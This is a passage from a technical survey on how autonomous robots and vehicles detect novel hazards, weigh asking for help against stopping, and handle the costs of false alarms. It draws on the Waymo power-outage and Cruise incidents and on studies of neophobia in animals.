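| Signal | Crashes averted, 50% autonomous | Crashes averted, 80% autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the image | 24% | 9% |
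| One collision predictor | 85% | 65% |
| One collision predictor plus novelty | 81% | 36% |
| Several collision predictors | 90% | 75% |
| Several collision predictors with redrawn images | 91% | 77% |

A car that asked for help at random 20% of the time would avoid about 20% of crashes, so the novelty score did worse than chance. This result supports Wang's finding with data from a real vehicle. Most of the improvement came from predicting collisions, and redrawing the images added only one or two points for the best method.

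The results assume that a person's help always prevents the crash. The method also needs recordings of collisions, which are cheap to collect with a toy car but not with a truck, and it covers only the outcomes its developers chose. For example, a collision predictor trained indoors would not recognize water that could ruin the electronics. The method can also miss new obstacles, because the encoder may behave unpredictably on unfamiliar images. If every redrawn image showed bare floor where the object stood, the predictors would all predict a clear path. In a simulation with traffic cones absent from training, the method still outperformed the same predictors without redrawn images, at least when the car drove itself most of the time.

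### Learning from the moments when people take over

A robot can learn about danger without crashing if a person steps in first. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, present WHIRL, a training method for a robot hand with 16 joints. The operator takes control by pressing a foot pedal, and the program records the pedal's position at every step. From the current latent state and an action, the world model predicts the next latent state, the reward, whether the episode will end, and the probability p that the operator will be in control at the next step. An ensemble of five dynamics models supplies the disagreement u. The policy then learns to prefer actions with a high value of

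predicted reward − (probability of ending) − 0.4p − u

Like ThriftyDAgger, the method combines measures of novelty and risk, but it uses them to shape the policy during training rather than to call for help. People usually step in before a failure is complete, so p can rise earlier than the probability that the episode will end.

Yin and colleagues compared WHIRL with a version that also learned from takeovers but had no world model. Afterwards the robot worked alone.

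| Task | Without world model | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Pick up a LEGO piece | 23 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Pick and place | 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Pull open a drawer | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Open a drawer, put an object in and close it | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

By the end of training on the drawer task, the operator controlled 1.8% of steps with WHIRL and 11.3% without the world model. When the researchers kept the world model but removed the takeover term, the robot took longer to stop needing help in both tasks they tried, so the term itself seems to help. But the researchers used only one operator, who knew which method was running, and did only one training run for each method and task.

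The takeover labels also cover few kinds of danger. The operator's rule was to step in only when the hand was about to leave its workspace, was losing its grip on an object, or had dropped one. The model therefore would not have learned to predict a takeover when the robot was about to crush something fragile. A more cautious operator would have produced different labels, so Yin and colleagues expect that the system may need recalibration for a new operator.

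To avoid relying on doubtful predictions, the program multiplies the whole score by a factor that falls as ensemble disagreement rises. The factor is 0.5 at a disagreement of 0.03 and about 0.05 at 0.06. In very unfamiliar states, where disagreement is high, the takeover warning and the novelty penalty therefore both have little effect on what the policy learns. All the tests used familiar objects in the region covered by the demonstrations, so they don't show how much this matters.

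### Asking a language model whether it matters

Large language models are trained on text about many hazards that a particular robot has never encountered. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system that uses this knowledge.

1. A small language model turns a description of the scene into a list of numbers and compares it with those of earlier, normal scenes. The scene counts as an anomaly if it is less similar to them than about 95% of normal scenes are to one another.
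2. A larger language model then decides whether the anomaly is harmless or the robot should retreat to one of several safe places that engineers have defined in advance.
3. Until the answer arrives, the planner chooses only movements that keep these retreats within reach, which usually means slowing down.

In one test, language models judged written scenarios for an air taxi, such as a fighter jet nearby (dangerous) or a plane on a known flight path (harmless). GPT-4 called for a retreat in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones when it reasoned step by step, and in 65% and 6% when it answered at once. Llama 2, a much smaller model, called for one in 52% and 46%, which is close to guessing. These models are now old, so current ones may well do better. The test was easier than real flight, though, because the text already named things a model would otherwise have to notice,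 such as ice on a helipad.

The delay is a problem for anything that moves. The first stage could run 20 times a second on a computer small enough for a drone, but GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average to reason through a scene. In that time the delivery robot would travel 28 metres at full speed. In 500 simulated drone flights that assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds, the drone reached the chosen retreat every time with AESOP, which allows for the delay, but only 23% of the time with a planner that kept a retreat available without allowing for it. To reduce the delay, *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a model with 7 billion parameters that NVIDIA designed for robotics.

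Newer models that take images directly as input still confuse the unusual with the dangerous. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues, 2026) presents 610 generated images of scenes that are safe, unusual, hazardous, or both unusual and hazardous, and tests whether six models can judge hazard and anomaly separately. The best result came from Gemini 3 Flash with four worked examples, and 23% of its answers were still wrong. In a test on another set of images, a model mistook ketchup on a person for blood and gave a false warning.

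Gemini detected 88% of the hazardous images, and 82% of the images it called hazardous really were. But half the test images were hazardous. If only one scene in 100 were hazardous and the model made errors at the same rates, about 4% of its warnings would be correct. These figures are rough because a few non-experts labeled the images and each category had only about 100. Asking about hazard and anomaly separately did seem to help. On the other set of images, the prompt that did this was significantly more accurate than an earlier one that asked only whether the scene was dangerous.

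*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) reports three robotic case studies in which vision-language models could warn of unsafe events before they happened. The tests were offline, however, and the paper leaves better handling of rare unsafe situations to future work.

A language model can recognize a hazard that is new to the robot if people have written about it or photographed it. It is less likely to help with a hazard specific to one machine, such as a loose wheel that locks in cold weather. AESOP also queries the larger model only when its novelty detector flags something unusual. If black ice is described only as "wet pavement", the detector won't flag it and AESOP won't query the larger model.

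### Hazards that nobody has labelled

Labels of harm let a robot ignore the snowman and be cautious near the road, but they cover only harm that someone has recorded or foreseen. Suppose a delivery robot can meet 1,000 kinds of hazard, each once every 10,000 kilometres on average, and its developers have recorded 10,000 kilometres of travel. By chance, about 37% of these hazards will be missing from the recordings. Each is rare, but the robot will meet one of the 370 or so missing hazards about every 27 kilometres.

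Novelty signals are needed for those encounters, even though harmless things such as snowmen will trigger most of their alarms. Novelty alone could make the robot slow down and look more closely, which has little downside, while a predicted collision could make it stop. This is roughly how AESOP works, and it avoids the mistake in Wang's experiment, where the steering direction depended on uncertainty alone.

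It is difficult to tell whether a novelty signal is worth keeping. Wang recommends testing every signal against recorded outcomes and rejecting it if the correlation is below 0.3 or the AUC is below 0.65. This rule is sensible for signals meant to predict known dangers, but the records contain only hazards that have already happened, so it could reject a signal that would have detected a new one. Developers can partly address this by leaving a known hazard out of training and checking whether the signal responds to it, as McAllister and colleagues did with traffic cones. The test needs several kinds of hazard, because a signal that responds to cones might still miss ice.

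## What does too much caution cost?

Most of the new things a robot encounters are harmless, so a robot that reacts to every alarm will usually react unnecessarily. Each of these reactions takes up time or a person's attention, and sometimes the cautious action itself causes harm.

### Fifty false alarms for each real one

Suppose a robot's hazard detector catches 95% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 5% of safe situations, and one situation in a thousand is hazardous. Out of 100,000 situations, 100 are hazardous and set off 95 alarms. The other 99,900 are safe and set off 4,995. The robot gets about 53 false alarms for each true one.

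When failures are rare, even an accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than true ones. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a monitor that detected 99% of a robot policy's failures in simulation, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs. If one run in a thousand failed, those rates would produce about 30 false alarms for each true one. On a real robot, the monitor's false-alarm rate was 13%. False alarms could not outnumber true ones in the real-robot tests, because more runs failed than succeeded, but they would on a robot that rarely fails.

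The first detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% to raise no more false alarms than true ones. Calibrating a threshold that strict with conformal prediction takes about a thousand normal runs.

### When to act, ask or stop

A detector with mostly false alarms can still be worth having, depending on what the robot does when the alarm sounds. Let p be the probability of a hazard, C the cost of a crash, S the cost of stopping and giving up the delivery, and Q the cost of a question, including the person's time and the robot's wait. Let m be the chance that the person wrongly approves a hazardous plan. If stopping is safe and the person never blocks a safe plan, the expected costs are

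drive on: pC

stop: S

ask: Q + p[mC + (1 − m)S]

The robot should choose the response with the lowest cost. The (1 − m)S term covers cases where the person spots the hazard and tells the robot to stop.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a crash costs the delivery company €1,000, an abandoned delivery €20 and a question €1, and that the person misses 10% of hazards. If p is the probability of a hazard, asking costs an average of €1 + €118p. Driving on is cheapest when p is below 0.11%, stopping is cheapest above 16%, and asking is cheapest in between. If the person never missed a hazard, asking would stay cheapest up to 95%.

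The table applies the rule to the detector that catches 95% of hazards.

| Situation | Chance of a hazard | Drive on | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.005% | €0.05 | €1.01 | €20 |
| Alarm | 1.9% | €18.70 | €3.20 | €20 |
| Alarm, but a long wait raises the cost of a question to €20 | 1.9% | €18.70 | €22.20 | €20 |
| Alarm, but the person approves everything | 1.9% | €18.70 | €19.70 | €20 |

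Over 1,000 situations, a robot without a detector would cost the company €1,000 in crashes. A robot that asked at every alarm would cost about €213, although 98% of its questions would be unnecessary. A robot that stopped at every alarm would cost about €1,068, which is more than having no detector.

*RESCUE* calculates a similar break-even point for a monitor on simulated robot-arm tasks. The monitor caught 87.9% of failures, but on average its alarm came at step 133 of 220, when most of the failing run was over. Acting on the alarms would have helped overall only if at most 1.01% of successful runs set one off, and the actual rate was 7.25%. In another test, even acting on a detector that caught every failure at the first step would have done more harm than good if its false-alarm rate exceeded about 10%.

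### The freezing robot problem

A robot can also stop without any alarm because its planner finds no path that it classifies as safe. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, call this the freezing robot problem. In crowds, a robot may stand still or make needless evasive movements even though a person could walk through.

Growing uncertainty seems to explain why a cautious robot can get stuck. Suppose a delivery robot predicts where an oncoming pedestrian will be, and its estimate of their sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. After one second, a band of two standard deviations on each side is 1.2 metres wide. After five seconds, it is 6 metres wide, twice the width of a 3-metre pavement, so a planner that has to stay out of the band treats the street as blocked.

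Engineers therefore tried to make the predictions sharper, or capped the uncertainty and replanned frequently. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that these fixes work only in sparse crowds. If three people walked side by side towards the robot and filled the pavement, the planner would find no gap even if it predicted exactly where each was heading. The people would make room if the robot kept coming, but the planner predicts each person's path as if the robot weren't there. Trautman and Krause conclude that predictive uncertainty has "little to do with" freezing.

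Their remedy is to predict the robot's path and the people's paths together. They start with a separate probability distribution for each path and multiply these distributions by a factor for every pair of bodies at every moment:

1 − α exp(−d / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two bodies, h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α = 0.99, a set of paths in which two bodies meet at one moment keeps only 1% of its original probability. In the most probable set, everyone then changes course a little to let the others pass. The robot takes the first step of its path in that set, observes the crowd again and repeats the calculation.

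In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this over about three months in a university cafeteria, where a robot had to cross 6 metres of lunchtime crowd. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other, and the researchers counted these runs as unsafe. The planner that predicted each person's movement separately was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs. The cooperative planner was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs, and in 19% of 108 runs when it also had a model of where people were likely to go, such as the pizza counter.

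Part of the gap arose because the best planner ran more often when the cafeteria was quiet. If it had faced the same mix of crowd densities as the planner that predicted people separately, its rate would have been about 32%, still half the other planner's rate.

Extreme caution made the other planner less safe. It found no way through the crowd, so it crept along the walls, where it couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid hitting things. A third planner, which slowed down for anyone in its way, was always safe, but it stopped moving forward at densities above 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8, where people stand nearly shoulder to shoulder, even the cooperative planner consistently failed.

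These results come from one cafeteria, with cameras overhead and an operator whose presence probably affected the crowd. Counting on people to make room could also be dangerous if someone doesn't see the robot. But later work is consistent with these results. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) still lists worst-case planning as a known cause of freezing in dense crowds. In *Deploying SICNav in the Field*, Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues (2025) report that a robot that models people's reactions travelled nearly 7 kilometres, indoors and outdoors, though they describe their analysis as preliminary.

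A world model that takes the robot's action as input could learn these reactions if its training recordings show people responding to a moving robot. If the robot always waited in those recordings, the model would have no examples of people making room.

### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may still ask a remote worker to confirm it can proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the number of requests spiked, replies came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

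Waymo (2026) later reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that its cars had no notable trouble during the first hours of the outage. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

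The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes for an answer.

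In its filing, Waymo attributes the requests to uncertainty about whether to proceed, but doesn't explain how the cars measure it. The queue would form with any signal, because the conditions that led one car to request help also affected the others. Suppose 800 cars each need help 1% of the time. If their needs are independent, about eight cars need help at any moment, and almost never more than 20. During a power cut their needs aren't independent, so hundreds of cars may need help at once.

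Requests can overload the remote staff just by arriving close together. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ten workers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 20 a minute. They can handle 300 requests spread over an hour. If the same 300 arrive within ten minutes, 100 are still waiting at the end, and the last car waits five more minutes. Waiting cars can also cause further delays. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if remote staff treat each car separately.

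A power outage that makes self-driving cars ask for help can also stop them from receiving it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco outage knocked out cellular networks, and warns that hundreds of frozen cars could get in the way after an earthquake. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), a Reuters story, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, call for additional permit requirements once a fleet grows beyond a certain size.

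### When the cautious action is dangerous

The cost rule assumed that stopping is safe. But if the delivery robot is halfway across a road and has a 3% chance of being hit while it stands there, stopping costs €50, including the lost delivery, while driving on after an alarm costs €18.70. Waiting for an answer would expose the robot to the same traffic.

Some machines can't pause when their model becomes uncertain. A fixed-wing drone must keep moving to stay in the air, so it can only circle or land. If it circles while waiting for an operator's help, and its battery lasts ten more minutes but the answer takes twelve, the answer comes too late. The drone therefore needs a landing site within reach before its uncertainty signal triggers.

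A robotaxi accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 involved a different cautious action, pulling over. A car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the car's software then misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision and began to pull over, with the woman still underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

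NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the US road safety regulator's closing summary, confirms that after some collisions the software could make the car try to pull out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was, including after hitting a person low on the ground. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

Pulling over is usually considerate, and in the power cut it would have kept Waymo's cars out of the way of ambulances. But in the Cruise accident, the car should have stayed put. The right choice depends on what has just happened around the car, which Cruise's software got wrong. An uncertainty alarm has the same problem, because it goes off when the agent's picture of its surroundings is least reliable. A fallback is therefore safer if it depends on a separate check, such as a sensor under the car that must show the space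 is clear before the car moves.

### People who stop checking

People who hear many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or ignore them (alarm fatigue). With 53 false alarms for each true one, an operator who handled 54 requests a day would see about one real hazard a day. An operator who approved every request without checking would be right 98% of the time but miss every hazard.

In the cost table, asking such an operator costs €1 more than driving on and prevents nothing. The robot's records would still show that a person had approved each risky action. A company that judged operators by speed or overall accuracy would reward this behavior. To measure m directly, the company could mix recordings of known hazards into the queue and count how many the operator approves.

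Alarms that always lead to a stop are hard to evaluate. If the delivery robot stops on a snowy street and nothing happens, the stop may have prevented an accident or may have been pointless, and the robot's records look the same in both cases. Developers can avoid this problem by running the detector silently while a person drives, then comparing its alarms with what happened.

### Caution that keeps the agent ignorant

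An agent that avoids whatever it is uncertain about never collects the data that would reduce its uncertainty. With a penalty weight of 1, for example, the delivery robot takes the salted street instead of the shortcut across the snow. It learns nothing about snow, so it makes the same choice the next day. If the shortcut really is worth the predicted 12 points and the street 10, the robot loses 2 points on every delivery until the snow melts.

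A supervised trial crossing would settle whether the short cut is safe. Suppose the trial takes staff time worth 20 points. If 100 deliveries remain, a safe short cut gains 200 points in total, so the trial is worthwhile if the chance that the short cut is safe exceeds 10%. This calculation holds only if the supervisor can prevent irreversible damage during the trial. Otherwise, the robot may be better off not finding out.

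### Ways to lower the cost

A robot with a graded response takes a minor precaution at the first alarm and a more disruptive one only if a second detector also raises an alarm. Suppose the delivery robot slows down and looks more closely at the first alarm, and a second detector with the same error rates examines the new view. If the two detectors make independent errors, 90% of hazards and 0.25% of safe situations set off both. Requiring both alarms reduces the number of false alarms for each true one from 53 to about three, but nearly doubles the share of missed hazards, to about 10%. In practice, a snowman that is new to one detector is probably new to the other, so the second check should measure something else, such as the predicted chance of a collision.

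The choice of signal also matters. Seo and colleagues' filter left far more attempts unfinished (28%) with total variance than with epistemic uncertainty.

A request budget like ThriftyDAgger's directly limits interruptions, which also limits the switching time that counts towards supervisor burden. But its thresholds come from the robot's past states, so almost every state could exceed them in a power cut. A fleet therefore also needs a limit on total requests and a safe default for cars that get no answer.

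Retraining on flagged cases can make later requests unnecessary. It raised success rates on real robots in the experiments by Römer and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues.

After the power cut, Waymo set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It also built a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, so that one update can replace hundreds of requests. The company says this reduces requests, but its filing includes no measurements.

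Making cars more decisive can leave them with too little caution. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo issued two recalls in November 2026, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Cars had entered closed freeway lanes in eleven incidents since the start of October, without collisions or injuries, and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Rivers does not link the recalls to the changes made after the power cut. Waymo has responded to the closed-lane incidents by keeping its cars off freeways for now.

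## What does animals' wariness of new things suggest for design?

An animal that flees from every unfamiliar thing loses food and time, but one that is never wary of unfamiliar things may get eaten or poisoned. Many species manage this trade-off partly through neophobia, the fear or avoidance of something because it is new. Some of what biologists have learned about neophobia also applies to robots.

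### What counts as neophobia

Neophobia differs from fear of a known threat, as when a rat avoids a food that once made it ill. It also differs from startle, a fast reflex to a sudden stimulus such as a looming shadow, which can occur even if the stimulus is familiar. Curiosity draws an animal towards new things, and an animal can be curious and wary at once. Sheldon (1969) found that animals preferred familiar stimuli when they first entered an environment and new ones once they had settled in. More novelty then tended to push their preference back towards the familiar. (Engineers make a similar switch when they reward a robot for disagreement in practice and penalize it in use.)

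Researchers usually measure neophobia by putting a new object beside familiar food and timing how long the animal takes to start eating. They compare this with the delay when there is no object, to control for hunger. In *Constitutive gene expression differs in three brain regions important for cognition*, 15 house sparrows took an average of 94 seconds to start eating without a new object and 1,031 seconds with one. The delay depended heavily on the object, averaging 2,275 seconds for a keychain and 212 for an egg. Caution also isn't a single setting, since *Spatial neophobia is still not correlated with object neophobia* found no significant link between sparrows' wariness of new objects and of new places.

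The zoologist S. A. Barnett introduced the term "neophobia" in 1958 for wild rats' avoidance of new objects. Wallace and Barnett recount in *Avoidance of New Objects by the Black Rat* (1990) that rats avoid an unfamiliar object in a place they know, but the same object doesn't stop them from exploring a newly opened area. In their own experiment, eight rats lived in a cross-shaped maze with two empty arms. When small metal or glass objects were placed in those arms, most of the rats took longer to enter, and for some the delay lasted all 12 days. Once inside, they behaved normally.

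It is hard to say when something is new enough to count as novel. Dorfman, Subach and Scharf (2026) argue in *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia* that no stimulus is completely new to an animal, because the brain compares each one with past experience. On this view, neophobia is partly fear of known threats that has spread to things resembling them. A robot's encoder also determines which things resemble each other, so a novelty alarm can only be as good as the encoder's measure of similarity.

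### Mismatch and conflict

Around 1960, the Soviet psychologist Evgeny Sokolov proposed that the brain builds a model of any repeated stimulus and compares new input with it. A mismatch triggers the orienting response, in which the animal pauses, turns towards the source and becomes more alert. If the input keeps matching the model, the response fades. This explains why people who have stopped reacting to a repeated tone react again when it gets quieter or is skipped. An alarm based on prediction error works similarly.

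People orient strongly to their own names, which are familiar, so importance matters as well as mismatch. Heart rate and skin conductance return to normal at different speeds, which suggests several responses rather than one. Fatigue in neurons could explain some of the fading without any internal model, but it doesn't easily explain a reaction to a missing tone.

In the 2000 version of Jeffrey Gray and Neil McNaughton's theory, the behavioral inhibition system becomes active when two goals conflict, such as eating and staying safe. It halts the current action, raises attention and starts risk assessment, for example by making a rat stretch forward and sniff. It also gives more weight to possible harm until one goal outweighs the other. The feeding test creates this conflict because hunger draws the animal to the dish and the object keeps it away.

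Much of the evidence comes from rodents given anti-anxiety drugs, which can also sedate them and impair their memory, so a change in hesitation is hard to interpret. Gray and McNaughton emphasize the hippocampus, while other accounts of fear give the central role to the amygdala. The theory is also difficult to refute, because almost any hesitation looks like a conflict in hindsight.

The two theories suggest that the delivery robot should respond to a mismatch by first directing its sensors at it, and should stop only if its task takes it towards the unfamiliar thing. It could then ignore a snowman in a garden but inspect one on the pavement. AESOP, the drone planner that consults a language model, already does something similar by making sure the drone can still retreat while the model assesses the risk. However, any sufficiently unusual scene triggers this response, whether or not it conflicts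 with the task.

### Why most alarms can be false

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains why evolved defenses so often respond to nothing. Suppose an animal hears a noise that could be a lion. If fleeing costs C_R, an attack costs C_D and fleeing gives complete protection, the animal should flee whenever the probability of a lion exceeds

C_R / C_D

In Nesse's example, an animal loses 100 calories by fleeing and 10,000 if it is attacked, so it should flee whenever a noise has more than a 1% chance of being a lion. Nesse concludes that 99% of these flights will be false alarms, and that this is normal. That figure applies only to noises right at the threshold. If half the noises that cause flight have a 1% chance of being a lion and half have a 21% chance, 89% of the flights are needless.

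This has the same form as the expected-cost rule for a robot that can either stop or drive on. The 1% threshold holds only if fleeing always works. If fleeing saves the animal only half the time, the threshold doubles to 2%, and if fleeing makes things worse, no probability of danger justifies it. The principle can also excuse almost any number of false alarms unless someone measures the harm from false alarms and from missed threats. An engineer can estimate both for a robot, but shouldn't assume that a jumpy robot is well designed because jumpy animals survive.

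### More caution where there is more danger

When a predator injures a fish or tadpole, the damaged skin releases chemicals that frighten others of the same species. These chemicals are evidence of an attack nearby, but don't identify the attacker. In 2013, Brown and colleagues exposed young convict cichlids and wood frog tadpoles to the chemicals several times a day for four days. The animals then showed fear of any new smell, but those kept in safe conditions did not.

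Ferrari, McCormick and colleagues (2015), in *Living in a risky world*, tested whether this helps. They gave young damselfish the chemicals three times a day for four days, then put them in pools with a predator for 22 hours. More of the treated fish survived, both with a lizardfish, which ambushes its prey, and with a moonwrasse, which chases it. But the treatment also made the fish react about 60% faster to an object dropped into the water, so faster reactions, rather than neophobia, may have saved them. The benefit may also depend on the predator, since Crane, Chivers and Ferrari (2018), in *Embryonic background risk promotes the survival of tadpoles facing surface predators*, note that it varied with the predator species in earlier studies.

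Safety reduces wariness of new things. Newly caught damselfish reacted to every new smell, even almond extract, but after ten days in a laboratory without danger they reacted to none. Four days of exposure to alarm chemicals brought the wariness back, though it was gone a week later. In fish exposed soon after they had settled on the reef, the wariness lasted at least two weeks.

Comparisons between species only partly fit this pattern. Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, tested 1,439 birds of 136 species. Migratory species were more neophobic, as one would expect if unfamiliar places are riskier. So were species with specialized diets, perhaps because they have less to gain from trying new things. Miller, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Socio-ecological correlates of neophobia in corvids*,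 tested 241 crows, jays and other corvids and found that species that use cities were less wary of new objects. Most of those species lived in different laboratories, however, so laboratory differences could explain some of the results.

Animals on islands with few predators often lose their wariness. *Island tameness* (Cooper, Pyron and Garland, 2014) compared how close a walking researcher could get to lizards of 66 species before they fled. Island lizards let the researcher come closer than mainland lizards, and the distance shrank as the islands got more remote. The study measured flight from a person, not a reaction to novelty. The pattern also has exceptions. In *High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards*, 58% of the lizards that researchers chased on islands escaped, compared with 14% on the nearby mainland.

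A simple calculation supports adjusting a robot's caution in the same way. If one situation in 1,000 is hazardous, an alarm from the hazard detector in the cost example means a 1.9% chance of a hazard. On an icy morning, when one in 50 is hazardous, the same alarm means a 28% chance. Given the costs invented for the delivery company, the robot should ask a person in the first case and stop in the second.

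Lekeufack and colleagues tried part of this idea in their simulated plaza, where the robot became more cautious after each loss and then slowly became less cautious. It learned only from its own losses, whereas the fish responded to injuries suffered by others. A delivery fleet could copy the fish by lowering every robot's alarm threshold after one of them skids, though this is still an untested analogy. Feyten, Ramnarine and Brown (2023) found in *Microhabitat conditions drive uncertainty of risk and shape neophobic responses* that wild guppies' neophobia varied with stream conditions that affect how much information they can get, so a robot might also adjust its caution in fog.

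### Small steps, one at a time

Biologists long believed that rats test new foods by eating a little of one and waiting to see whether it makes them ill. *Diet sampling by wild Norway rats offered several unfamiliar foods* (Beck, Hitchcock and Galef, 1988) checked this with the offspring of wild rats. Each rat had four cups of food. In one group, one cup held the usual food and the other three held new flavors. In the other group, all four held the usual food.

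The rats ate the new foods more slowly, but they didn't test them separately. After eating one new food for 20 seconds, about 70% started on a second within half an hour, and they waited no longer between cups than rats with only familiar food. If one of the foods had been poisonous, they would have had trouble telling which. Testing new foods one at a time, as biologists had thought rats did, is still a good strategy, but the rats' behavior isn't evidence for it.

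A robot can follow the rule of trying one new thing at a time more strictly than an animal can. If a delivery robot gets new tires on the day of the first snow and then skids, its developers won't know which change was responsible, so they should introduce the changes separately. The robot can also test a surface at low speed. At a quarter of its usual speed, it slides only 14 centimetres on ice before it stops, which is enough to measure its grip.

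Amodei and colleagues recommended low-stakes experiments of this kind. Many planners already move in small steps, but nothing ensures the steps are reversible. A small test can also mislead if the danger appears only at full scale or after a delay. Thin ice over a pond may support the front wheels but not the whole robot, and water can take hours to ruin its electronics.

### Letting wariness fade

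Rats can get used to new food quickly. Modlinska and Stryjek (2016), in *Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment*, studied a colony of about 50 on a Polish farm where food and furniture were always changing. They coated familiar pellets with a new spice for five days at a time. On the first day the rats hesitated longer and were more likely to sniff the food and leave, but by the third day they hesitated no longer than usual. The experiment covered five spices and one colony, and the researchers couldn't tell individual rats apart.

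Danger may slow this process. In *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish* (2024), Thapa, Salahinejad and colleagues gave zebrafish 15 doses of alarm chemicals over five days and then moved them to a new tank. Untreated fish swam more in the second four minutes than in the first, but treated fish did not.

Engineers have most often tried the idea of wariness that fades with experience. Ensemble disagreement falls as the models learn about a new place, and Sirius-Fleet loosens its novelty threshold as a task needs fewer interventions. Neither change depends directly on whether the new thing was harmless. Adaptive conformal inference can even stop the alarm on ice where the robot still slides. In contrast, a rat that falls ill after eating a new food avoids that food from then on, so its wariness fades only if the outcome is good.

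The number of good outcomes matters too. Three harmless exposures show with 95% confidence only that the risk is below 63% per exposure. If stopping costs €20 and a crash costs €1,000, the robot should keep stopping until there is 95% confidence that the risk is below 2%, which takes 149 harmless exposures under similar conditions. The robot would have to collect most of these under supervision or at low speed.

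Dorfman and colleagues explain that when an animal learns to suppress a fear, the old memory survives alongside the new one, and the fear can return. A robot could similarly store its original threshold and restore it after an accident or a change of season.

### Learning from others

Young rats can avoid a poison they have never tasted. In *Social factors in the poison avoidance and feeding behavior*, adult wild rats learned to avoid one of two foods after researchers poisoned it, and their pups then ate none of it. The pups kept avoiding it even after the researchers moved them away from the adults. The researchers proposed that pups follow adults to food, learn to recognize that food and avoid everything else because of their own neophobia.

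This means the pups hadn't learned that the other food was dangerous, and they would have avoided a safe one too. A robot that copies a person's route could make the same mistake. WHIRL trains a robot hand using the moments when an operator takes over. These are more informative than a copied route because each takeover marks a particular action as bad, but the robot still misses problems that the operator misses.

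Robots could also share warnings, but a fleet that runs the same software makes the same mistakes. If 50 robots flag the same harmless decoration as a hazard, their reports are closer to one piece of evidence than to 50. The robots could avoid part of this problem by sharing what happened afterwards, such as a measured skid.

### Where the precedent fails

Natural selection set animals' thresholds through an enormous number of deaths. Nonacs and Blumstein (2010), in *Predation Risk and Behavioral Life History*, put the odds against a young ant queen founding a colony, or an acorn becoming an oak, at probably more than 10,000 to 1. Human trapping and poisoning may have produced rats' fear of new objects, since Wallace and Barnett report lasting avoidance only in species that live alongside people.

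No company could tune a robot this way. Suppose a better threshold would reduce the share of robots destroyed each year from 1% to 0.9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company would need to run about 148,000 robots with each threshold for a year, and about 2,800 robots would be destroyed across both groups. Developers can tune the threshold in a simulator without destroying real robots, but only for hazards they thought to simulate.

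Inherited caution also fails when the world changes faster than selection can respond. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* reports that an estimated 95% of bird and mammal extinctions since 1500 happened on islands, in large part because tame animals were vulnerable to hunters and newly introduced predators. On Menorca, introduced predators eventually wiped out the native lizard on the main island. *From tameness to wariness* reports that its surviving relatives on nearby islets reacted no more to snake scent than to an odorless control. Engineers can update a robot's software overnight, which is an advantage over natural selection, but the robot's surroundings can change just as fast.

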